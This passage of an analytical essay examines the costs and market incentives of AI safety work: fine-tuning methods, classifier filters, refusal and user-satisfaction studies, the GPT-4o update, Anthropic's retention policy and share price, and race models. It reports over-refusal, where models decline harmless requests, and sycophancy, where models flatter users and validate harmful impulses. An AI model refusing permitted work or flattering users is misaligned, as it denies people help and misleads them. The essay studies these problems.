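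If training on unfamiliar text reduces performance, a developer could have the model write its own safety examples. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model towards refusing, collects the safety reasoning it produces, and trains the model on that reasoning. The paper reports a favourable balance of safety and reasoning ability in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models.

Unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation, though, because DirectRefusal does little harm when the training is allowed to change less of the model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, reproduced the safety tax on three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They then repeated the training with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W independently.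 LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction built from two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

Here r is the rank, which sets how thin B and A are, and α scales the correction. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 1 adjusts 8,000.

A rank of 1 was enough to make the models about as safe as ordinary fine-tuning did, while keeping most or all of their ability in mathematics, science and programming. Performance fell slightly in some cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model on programming, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation resembles Young's picture of safety as a single direction inside the model. They suggest that learning to refuse requires changing only one or a few directions, but ordinary fine-tuning also disturbs dozens of others, some of which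 matter for reasoning.

Their theory also predicts where LoRA will fail. In a simplified model, the damage to an existing ability is proportional to

(rank used − rank needed) / (number of dimensions the ability occupies).

With the same excess rank, safety training harms an ability that occupies 10 dimensions ten times as much as one that occupies 100. Reasoning seems to be spread widely enough to tolerate a poor choice of rank. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave safety training to a model whose main ability was following instructions, LoRA no longer helped preserve that ability, as the theory predicted. So a developer can't assume that a method which protects one ability will protect others. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tested safety only with plain harmful questions, not attempts to trick the model, so the training may be less effective in use than in their tests.

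Newer methods combine several of these ideas. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects training questions of moderate difficulty, and finishes with reinforcement learning that uses rewards a program can check. The paper claims that this improves safety with no loss of general ability. Its measure of the tax can't fall below zero, so it can't show a gain in general ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other approaches, such as freezing the parameters most important for reasoning or using shorter reasoning in the safety examples.

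Reviewers of this research disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the available remedies reduced the loss but left a slight one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, found that the studies measure different things under different conditions. It concluded that they support testing safety and usefulness together, but not assuming a loss. *EvalSafetyGap*'s conclusion fits the evidence better. The heavy losses come from full fine-tuning on short, uniform refusals, a crude method that a developer can avoid. Better training could easily still leave a loss of a point or two, which tests with 30 problems would not detect.

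Most of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that experiments on small models alone could mislead, because the effect they measured changed from a loss to a gain as models grew. The figures above are therefore not a reliable guide to gains or losses in the largest commercial models. Keeping a model's written reasoning readable, so that people can check it, can also reduce performance, because the developer may have to give up training methods that improve answers but make the reasoning impossible to follow.

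### Filters that check requests and answers

A developer can also put a filter around a model instead of changing it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a system for Claude, in which one extra model checks what the user sends and another checks what Claude writes. Anthropic used its smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku model for the checks to save money. They still added an estimated 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to answer a request, assuming an efficient set-up that reuses earlier calculations.

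Anthropic measured the effect on ordinary users by running the system on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from its free and Pro services. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could be noticeably higher or lower. Some of these refusals may also have been correct, because the user was asking for something harmful.

Thorough checks of harmless conversations use much of the computing. The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduces this by checking in two stages. First, a linear probe takes numbers Claude has already calculated while processing the conversation and adds them up with fixed weights, which requires very little computing. Larger classifiers examine the request and the answer together only if the probe flags something suspicious. Anthropic compared this design with three others, including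 its own version of the older system, and reported that the new one needed the least computing. It also measured refusals during each system's first week with real customers and judged the new system's rate acceptable.

Suppose the probe adds 1 per cent to the computing for every request and sends 5 per cent of requests to a checker, which adds another 25 per cent for each request it examines. The average increase is 1 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.25 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if the checker examined every request. Wrong refusals also become rarer, because both stages have to flag a harmless request before it is blocked. If 5 per cent of harmless requests reach the checker and it wrongly blocks 2 per cent of those, only 0.1 per cent of harmless requests are blocked. But the checker never sees harmful requests that the probe misses.

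### Over-refusal and safe completions

Counting wrong refusals in real conversations shows how often customers encounter them. Researchers also test models on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process that has frozen a computer, and these tests give much higher rates. For example, a model might refuse 20 per cent of the test questions. If only 1 in 100 real requests resembles those questions and the model answers all the others, it wrongly refuses 0.2 per cent of real requests. The higher figure may still matter to a nurse or a security engineer, whose ordinary work involves many questions that sound dangerous.

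Safety tests can hide over-refusal, and some reward it. One of the two safety tests that Jia and colleagues used scores a model by how often it refuses, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues give "what is the f word in spanish?" as an example of a harmful question. A model trained on DirectRefusal declined to answer, which counts as an improvement even though someone learning Spanish might ask this. The version trained on SafeChain didn't refuse but wrongly said that Spanish has no such word, so it was neither safer nor more useful.

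Bai and colleagues had already seen that a flat refusal is often a poor answer. They wanted a model that would act like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. Their data couldn't teach this because the workers had always picked the more harmful answer, so the model learned what to avoid but was never shown what a good reply would look like.

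OpenAI later built a training method around this kind of reply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward based on the model's answer rather than on a guess about the user's intentions. Unsafe answers lose points in proportion to the harm they could do. Helpful answers gain points, including indirectly helpful ones, such as those that offer a safer alternative. Suppose somebody asks how burglars get past a common type of door lock. A model trained to refuse has to classify the person as a worried householder or a burglar, and will sometimes be wrong. A model trained on safe completions can explain that the lock is weak and recommend a replacement, without giving instructions for opening it.

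OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it had trained this way, with its earlier model o3, which it had trained to refuse. It reports that GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, made less serious mistakes when it failed, and was substantially more helpful. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that safe completions caused the improvements. OpenAI also ran controlled experiments and reports that human and automated judges consistently favoured the new method. If so, moving from refusals to safe completions improves both safety and usefulness, like replacing the keyword filter in the earlier example. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and scoring each answer separately could miss a user who assembles something harmful from several partial answers.

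*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes growing research interest in explanations and safer alternatives, partly because models that learn only to refuse may be learning a surface habit. Its method steers the model to explain why it is refusing a harmful request and suggest something constructive. This approach is more cautious than OpenAI's because it tries to make refusals more useful without making them less frequent.

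### The bill for a million requests

Suppose a developer handles one million requests a month and spends one cent on computing for each, or $10,000 in total. A filter that needs 20 per cent more computing and wrongly refuses 0.4 per cent of requests would add $2,000 a month to its costs and leave 4,000 harmless requests unanswered. With the figures Anthropic measured in 2025, the extra cost would be $2,370, with 3,800 more refusals than without a filter.

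Whether $2,000 is a lot depends on the developer's profit. If it charges 1.5 cents for each answer and nothing for a refusal, its monthly revenue before it added the filter was $15,000, of which $5,000 was profit. With the filter, its revenue is $14,940, its costs are $12,000 and its profit is $2,940. The filter has raised computing costs by 20 per cent and cut profit by 41 per cent. The developer could restore its profit by raising its price to about 1.7 cents, but a customer who sees no benefit from the filter may then prefer a rival that charges 1.5 cents.

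In this example the refusals directly cost only $60 in lost sales, much less than the extra computing, but they could cost more if they drive customers away. If each of the 4,000 refusals lost the developer 50 cents, they would cost as much as the extra computing. For a service with a $20 monthly subscription, this would take one cancellation for every 40 refusals.

The two costs also have different remedies. A two-stage filter that adds 2.25 per cent to computing would cut the monthly bill from $2,000 to $225. Halving the number of wrong refusals instead would recover only $30 in direct sales, but it might keep customers worth much more.

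### Costs that benchmarks miss

Safety training can require very little computing. Huang and colleagues needed ten minutes on eight processors for DirectRefusal and about fifteen for SafeChain. Most of the cost is in the other work that training requires. OpenAI had to find, test and instruct the contractors who trained InstructGPT, and answer their questions as they worked. This helps explain why alignment training for GPT-3 took as long as Leike reported. The developer earns nothing from the new model during such a delay, though the delay doesn't change the model's test scores.

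Benchmarks also miss some of the faults most likely to make customers leave. Anthropic's early assistant answered mild complaints with advice to seek therapy. People who talked to it would have noticed this within minutes, but the fault would not necessarily have lowered its score on any of the seven tests that Bai and colleagues used, because those tests consist of things like trivia and school science questions.

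An average score can also hide a serious loss for one group of customers. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) tested a method that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Scores for extracting information from text fell by 0.55 points, too little to distinguish from chance, and scores on a task that used the JSON data format fell by 3.52 points. Scores on a routing task fell by 30.16 points, and this task was the worst affected in all eight training runs. The average loss of about 11 points is much larger than the first two losses and much smaller than the third.

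A developer also could not have predicted the damage just by checking which tasks the training data covered. The model got worse at the JSON task despite 171 related training examples, but hardly changed at extraction, which no examples directly covered. The paper found that the losses broadly followed how well each task's format matched the training data. A company that uses the model to route support requests would need to test that task itself, ideally before the developer replaces the old version.

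## Do customers and investors reward safety?

Benchmark scores measure how safety training changes a model, but not whether customers mind the changes. Researchers have studied this by showing people safer and less safe answers and recording which they preferred. People often preferred the less safe answer, though their preferences depended a great deal on how the model refused.

### How users react to refusals

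Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a request, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Pasch analysed nearly 50,000 of these contests. He labelled a sample of answers by hand, then used the sample to train a small language model to find the refusals among the rest and classify them as ethical or technical. A refusal is ethical if the chatbot declines on the grounds that the request is harmful or improper, and technical if it says it lacks some ability, such as access to today's news.

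Ethical refusals won significantly fewer votes than ordinary answers, and fewer than technical refusals. Neither kind of refusal helps the user, so people seem to object to the moral judgement as well as to the missing answer. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

The votes probably overstate what a refusal costs a developer. A visitor to Chatbot Arena sees the refusal next to another model's answer, while a subscriber with one assistant rarely sees how a rival would have answered. Visitors also pay nothing, and some come to provoke the models. A developer would want to know how many subscribers cancel because of refusals, which the votes don't measure. *RAW* (2026) proposes a way to measure the causal effect of refusals in publicly deployed models, which would come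 closer to answering that question.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 participants judged chatbot responses that ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance. The type of response accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in participants' ratings of how ethically appropriate it was, while the intentions of the person asking accounted for 0.04 per cent. The most successful compromise, giving general information without details that someone could act on, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. More satisfied participants tended to be more willing to use the chatbot again.

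This supports OpenAI's move from refusals to safe completions, since a developer can apparently avoid much of the annoyance without giving users anything dangerous. But the second figure suggests that customers' approval is a poor guide to what a model should refuse, because participants hardly distinguished between people who meant harm and people who didn't, and safety rules exist largely to make that distinction.

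### Flattery

People may not notice when a chatbot flatters them, though they notice a refusal at once. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them whether or not they deserve it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

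They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering or a more neutral response. In the other, they talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. People who received the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologising. They still rated its responses as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

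Cheng and colleagues found these effects across a broad population, not only among people who were vulnerable or new to the technology. An exploratory analysis suggests the effects arose partly because the flattering chatbot was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or discuss that person's point of view.

A measure against flattery therefore does badly on the earlier test of whether safety serves customers. Some of the harm from flattery falls on the friend or partner who never gets an apology. The rest falls on the user, who mistakes the flattery for good advice. A developer that trained its model on users' ratings would tend to get more flattery, and its satisfaction figures would improve as the advice got worse.

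The experiments recorded people's stated intentions shortly after they used the chatbot. Some might stop using it after following bad advice for a few months, but only if they connected the advice with the result. A social media experiment measured actual behaviour over several weeks and found a similar conflict.

Social networks earn most of their money from advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, tested whether rude and hostile posts make people stay longer. According to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), the researchers recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter (now X) and YouTube, who installed a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts from a randomly chosen group.

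People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Their own posts were also less toxic, so reducing toxic content helped other users but cost the platforms money. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found evidence that toxic content makes people curious. People may click on an insult to see what the argument is about without being glad they read it.

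A developer that charges a fixed subscription for its chatbot has less reason to prolong conversations, because each extra message adds computing costs but no revenue. It still wants subscribers to return often enough to renew. If the chatbot were free and carried advertising, the developer would have much the same incentive as a social network to keep people using it for longer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

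OpenAI learned how far user approval can mislead a developer when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, began withdrawing it three days later, and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

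OpenAI's standard tests of the new version looked good. In an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh their impressions against favourable test results. It decided to release the new version based on those results, and later called this the wrong decision.

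Within days, users were posting examples of ChatGPT praising plainly bad ideas. OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day, it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would be willing to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

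The public embarrassment shows that the market punishes flattery when it becomes absurd. Milder flattery is harder for users to spot, and later reporting suggests that it is good for business. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) reported that people who tested the April version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. Daily visit counts are the same whether people return for good advice or for praise.

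When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold, and the company restored the old one for paying customers within days. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The company set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

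The evidence doesn't show that safety caused the disappointing figures. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than tone, and OpenAI also faced strong competition. The most attached users may also have been a small group. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026, it said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day, although people on the free plan couldn't choose it. Still, this episode is the closest thing to commercial data on flattery, and it agrees with the experiments.

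### Do businesses buy safer models?

Business customers may behave differently from individual subscribers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that enterprises want models they can control. His claim is plausible where a model's faults would harm the business itself, for example by leaking its files. A large company can also employ people to test a model before buying it, which few individuals would do.

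Anthropic has sold well to businesses. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a November 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures of 495 decision-makers at US enterprises. Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what enterprises spent on language models, up from 12 per cent in 2023. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its survey isn't independent, and market share doesn't show why customers bought. Anthropic's share was higher in coding, at 54 per cent, and many of those customers may simply have thought that Claude wrote better code.

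To separate these explanations, we would need buyers to choose between models that perform equally well but differ in safety. Anthropic nearly created such a test in June 2026, when it attached a new safety condition to its most capable models. The condition concerned customers' records and didn't affect the quality of the models' answers.

### Data retention for Claude Fable

Some businesses have contracts for zero data retention, under which a developer deletes their requests and the model's answers. Anthropic withdrew this option for Claude Fable 5 and its other "Mythos-class" models, the most powerful it sells. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic would start keeping requests and answers for 30 days on 9 June 2026, on every platform that offered these models. Nothing changed for subscribers to its consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their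 data for safety purposes.

Anthropic described the rule as "part of our safety work", and its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives a fuller explanation. A sophisticated attacker can split a cyberattack into many small tasks across several sessions and accounts. Each request may look innocent to a filter that checks it and immediately deletes it, so Anthropic needed stored records to see the pattern. It also wanted to catch people using a company's stolen login details. Anthropic denied that it wanted the data for training, and said it had never trained on enterprise data without permission.

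Anthropic acknowledged in a report that its data retention rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt similar rules. They didn't, and OpenAI announced its own zero-retention arrangement in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

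Anthropic lost some business because of the rule. The company says that many enterprises, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required retention, and some declined to use Fable 5. This safety measure also reduced the independent evidence about what the model could do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI systems, wouldn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 because this would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

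It is much harder to say how much revenue Anthropic lost. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the company's stock market prospectus discusses the problem. He lists the problem as one of several possible reasons for slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, along with customers' dislike of some recent Claude models, the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and claims that usage dips in the summer.

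Figures collected in *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), from a German investor site, show the slowdown. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and about $17 billion in the third, so the quarterly increase fell from $6.9 billion to about $5.4 billion. If the retention rule had cost Anthropic a tenth of its potential third-quarter revenue, the loss would have been about $1.9 billion. But the same slowdown could have happened if the rule had cost a small fraction of that, so we can infer little from these totals about how much the rule cost.

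In September, Anthropic changed course and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it had designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. For those customers, Anthropic gave up the records it had said in June were necessary.

An early version of the new system became available on 23 November. Anthropic still requires 30 days of records, but customers can store them in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. According to Metz, Anthropic's software scans the stored data occasionally, for 15 minutes at a time, looking for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds a problem, the customer receives the details and decides what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't read the records.

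This system may come close to the kind of improvement that makes a product both safer and more useful. One customer said it could now use AI in regulated parts of its business where it couldn't before. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system and expects the extra storage fees to be immaterial.

Its protection depends on who is misusing the model, though. A bank whose login details have been stolen will want to investigate. But if the customer is the attacker, the detailed warning goes to them, and Anthropic learns only that something may be wrong. Under the June rule, Anthropic could have examined the records itself.

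The episode suggests that businesses will pay for safety that protects them, and will help design it, but will resist measures that expose their data to protect other people. It also shows the effect of competition, since Anthropic might have kept its original rule for longer if OpenAI had imposed one too.

### What Anthropic told investors

Investors have a different reason to care about safety, because they profit if other investors later value the company more highly. A safety measure can therefore raise the share price before it brings in any money, or lower the price if people expect it to reduce sales.

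In a draft of its prospectus, which Wang and Soni of Reuters reviewed in September 2026, Anthropic said it believes that building reliable, trustworthy and secure systems is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". It also said, in Reuters' paraphrase, that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing and expensive staff.

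Both statements can be true, since a company can believe that an investment will pay off without being able to show it. But neither is strong evidence. Companies often say things like the first when they are selling shares, and they include warnings like the second partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told CBS News that such companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

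Even by that standard, Anthropic disclosed a lot. Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in the public filing and included the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the main body of the earlier draft, risk factors filled about 80 of 261 pages, compared with about 38 of 277 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Investors still bought $81 billion of shares. They were evidently willing to own a company that warned of disaster, but this doesn't mean they would accept lower profits to prevent one.

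Anthropic was more definite about new models, which it said drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. It also said that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. By this account, delaying a model should hurt the business.

### The share price on 30 November

On Monday 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, to close at $106.45, according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise does not by itself show that investors were rewarding safety.

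Economists who want to estimate the effect of an announcement on a share price usually begin by working out how the share would have moved without it. In a simple version,

A = R − bM,

where R is the share's actual return that day, M is the return on the wider market, and b is how strongly the share normally responds to the market. A is the abnormal return, the part that market movements don't explain. Suppose similar companies' shares rose by 3 per cent that day and Anthropic's normally move twice as much. The market would then explain 6 percentage points of the rise and leave 9.9 unexplained.

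It is hard to estimate b because researchers typically use months of earlier prices, and Anthropic had been on the stock market for only six trading days, during which its price swung widely. The company had sold its shares at $83. According to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, they reached $115.10 on the first day, 19 November, and fell to $73.85 on 25 November. By the close on Friday 27 November, before Amodei had said anything about a delay, they had risen 24 per cent from that low, to $91.88. They kept rising, to a record $122.18 on 3 December.

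Even a reliable estimate of the abnormal return would include the effects of everything else that happened to Anthropic that day. For example, MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading on 30 November. Funds that track an index must own the shares in it, so they had to buy regardless of what they thought of Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported the date on 20 November, which gave other traders more than a week to buy first in the hope of selling to the funds.

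This doesn't settle the question either. SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 7 per cent on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride*. Index funds' buying can raise a share price, but other investors may sell more than the funds buy.

*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* mentions two other influences: speculation among investors that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations, and reports of an upcoming announcement about encryption. Investors traded about 377 million shares, more than a third of the roughly 980 million that Anthropic had sold in the listing. Many buyers may have planned to hold the shares for only a few hours.

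The timing helps a little in explaining why the shares rose. An Austrian finance site posted the Financial Times' *Anthropic delays next model launch to improve safety* (2026) at 15:09. If that was local time, the news came out about 20 minutes before trading began in New York. The shares opened at $96.71, up 5.3 per cent, so investors could already have responded to the delay. Two thirds of the day's gain came later. That later gain may have included both a slower response to Amodei's announcement and index buying, and the price alone can't separate them.

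The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. It added about $190 billion to Anthropic's market value, more than five times the company's revenue over the 12 months to September. Six extra weeks of safety work would have to prevent an enormous loss or attract an enormous number of customers to be worth that much by itself.

Investors who did welcome the delay might also have had reasons unrelated to safety. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another article from the German site, mentions the perception that a company that puts safety before speed will have a better position with regulators, but adds that outsiders can't tell which factor was decisive. Amodei also called for laws that would block any developer from training or deploying models whose capabilities had outrun their safety, and investors might have liked the prospect of rivals having to slow down too. And postponing a training run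 frees computing power to serve paying customers, which would have appealed to investors who knew how often Anthropic had run short of it.

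## Which safety work will the market leave unfunded?

Customers and investors reward a developer for safety only as far as they benefit from it themselves. We can identify the work this leaves unfunded by comparing what a safety measure saves everyone with what it saves the developer.

### Private and social returns

Suppose an accident would do $5 billion of harm, and a developer can spend $10 million on a measure that makes it one percentage point less likely. On average, the measure prevents $50 million of harm, five times its cost. But a developer that would bear only 10 per cent of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs, saves an average of $5 million and has no financial reason to go ahead. If it bore 20 per cent, it would break even.

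A developer that cares only about profit will pay for a measure when

fpH + V > C.

Here f is the share of the harm that the developer bears, p is the reduction in the chance of the harm, H is the size of the harm, V is the extra profit from customers who value the measure, and C is its cost. Society gains whenever pH is greater than C, even if f and V are both zero. V was zero in the example, but if customers would pay $6 million more for the safer product, the developer that bears 10 per cent of the harm would gain $11 million in all and go ahead. The market is most likely to neglect work for which f and V are both small.

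*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes this gap for self-driving cars. A faulty car can hurt its passengers, pedestrians and other drivers. Buyers will pay to protect themselves, but companies tend to under-invest in protecting people who aren't their customers. Similarly, a company selling facial recognition might prefer a system that nobody could misuse, but the safeguards may cost it more than they return if it isn't liable for misuse and no regulation prevents that misuse.

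According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the harm to the victim is an externality. Delay alone can greatly weaken the incentive. If the $5 billion accident were ten years away and the developer discounted future money at 10 per cent a year, the $50 million saving would be worth about $19 million today. The developer would have to bear 52 per cent of the harm to break even, up from 20 per cent.

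This case for under-investment rests more on theory than measurement. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared AI harms to pollution and tobacco but acknowledged that empirical evidence on the question was scarce.

Companies also have too little incentive to prevent very unlikely harms that would exceed what the company is worth. A $10 million safety measure that cuts the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by one in a million saves society $50 million on average. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so the measure saves the company at most $1 million. The company would turn it down even if courts held it fully liable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers are too poor to pay damages, so this limit probably matters only for the largest catastrophes.

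An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, described the extreme case, in which developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that automates the whole economy but would never have to compensate anyone if it caused human extinction. The developers' owners and staff would die too, so they have some personal reason to be careful, but their lives are a tiny fraction of the loss.

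### Races in which safety slows a developer down

The calculation so far leaves out rivals. A developer that delays a release for more tests may lose market share to a less cautious competitor. Several research groups have modeled mathematically how this affects safety. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The key assumption is that each unit of safety reduces a team's progress by one unit.

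Teams also differ from a single careful planner because they want to beat each other. The model represents this as enmity, e. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

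s = μ/(en),

up to the maximum of 1. More teams, or more enmity between them, mean less safety. The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 1, so that the largest possible difference in capability is equal to what a team gains by abandoning safety entirely.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if no team knows any capability | Risk of disaster if every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
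| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Knowledge raises the risk here because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. This isn't a good argument for secrecy, though, because Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust, and a later model by Emery-Xu and others found that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk. The exception was a fiercely competitive race in which a team could almost guarantee victory by cutting safety.

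Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy as much computing power as they want and divide it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and a disaster costs every developer something. If it spends X units of computing on safety and Y on performance, its performance p and safety s are

p = BY^β and s = AX^α / p^θ.

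A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more computing. Safety, s, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. The important number is θ, which sets how steeply safety falls as performance rises. A high θ means a heavy safety tax. If only safe systems perform well in the market, θ may be close to zero or even negative.

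For identical developers, a higher price for computing makes the world safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which makes this threshold 1, and a developer with s = 9 doubles both kinds of spending because computing has become cheaper. If θ is 0.5, s rises to 10.7 and the risk of disaster falls from 10 per cent to 8.5 per cent. If θ is 1.5, s falls to 7.6 and the risk rises to 11.7 per cent, so an increase in safety spending is weak evidence that safety has improved.

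Jensen and colleagues also considered who should receive subsidised computing. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But a moderate subsidy to a slightly more careful developer often reduces safety overall, because its rivals cut corners to keep up and the careful developer may not be able to offset the added risk. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer at many settings but did not prove them mathematically.

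### Supply chains in which customers pay for safety

Many AI products reach the public through two companies, one that provides a general model and one that builds it into a service. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, adds its own safety training and decides how much to sell. When a chatbot makes a mistake, the firms lose reputation or face penalties. The provider doesn't, but it can charge more for a safer model.

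Competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take business from the other agencies. This is a gain for the agency, but for the industry as a whole it only moves profit from one member to another. In Tsoy's model, each firm's incentive to invest exceeds the industry's by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

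where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their services are. With five agencies and γ = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3.

When Tsoy also counts what consumers gain from cheaper services, the best incentive for the public good in this example is 2.5 times the industry's, so the agencies spend slightly too little. Neither figure includes the harm that accidents do to consumers.

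The provider may under-invest in safety because it doesn't receive the full value of its work. Suppose extra safety training would cost it $6 million and save ten firms $1 million each. If bargaining gives the provider half of the savings, it collects $5 million and declines to do the training, although the provider and the firms together would have been $4 million better off. The firms would be willing to pay more as a group, but each negotiates its own fee. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the provider and recover some of the cost by taxing the firms that benefit.

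Making the provider liable for accidents has less effect on safety spending than we might expect. If a regulator transfers part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety spending stays the same. New liability gives the provider and the firms more reason to prevent accidents, but it also reduces their profits and therefore their sales, so they have less business to protect.

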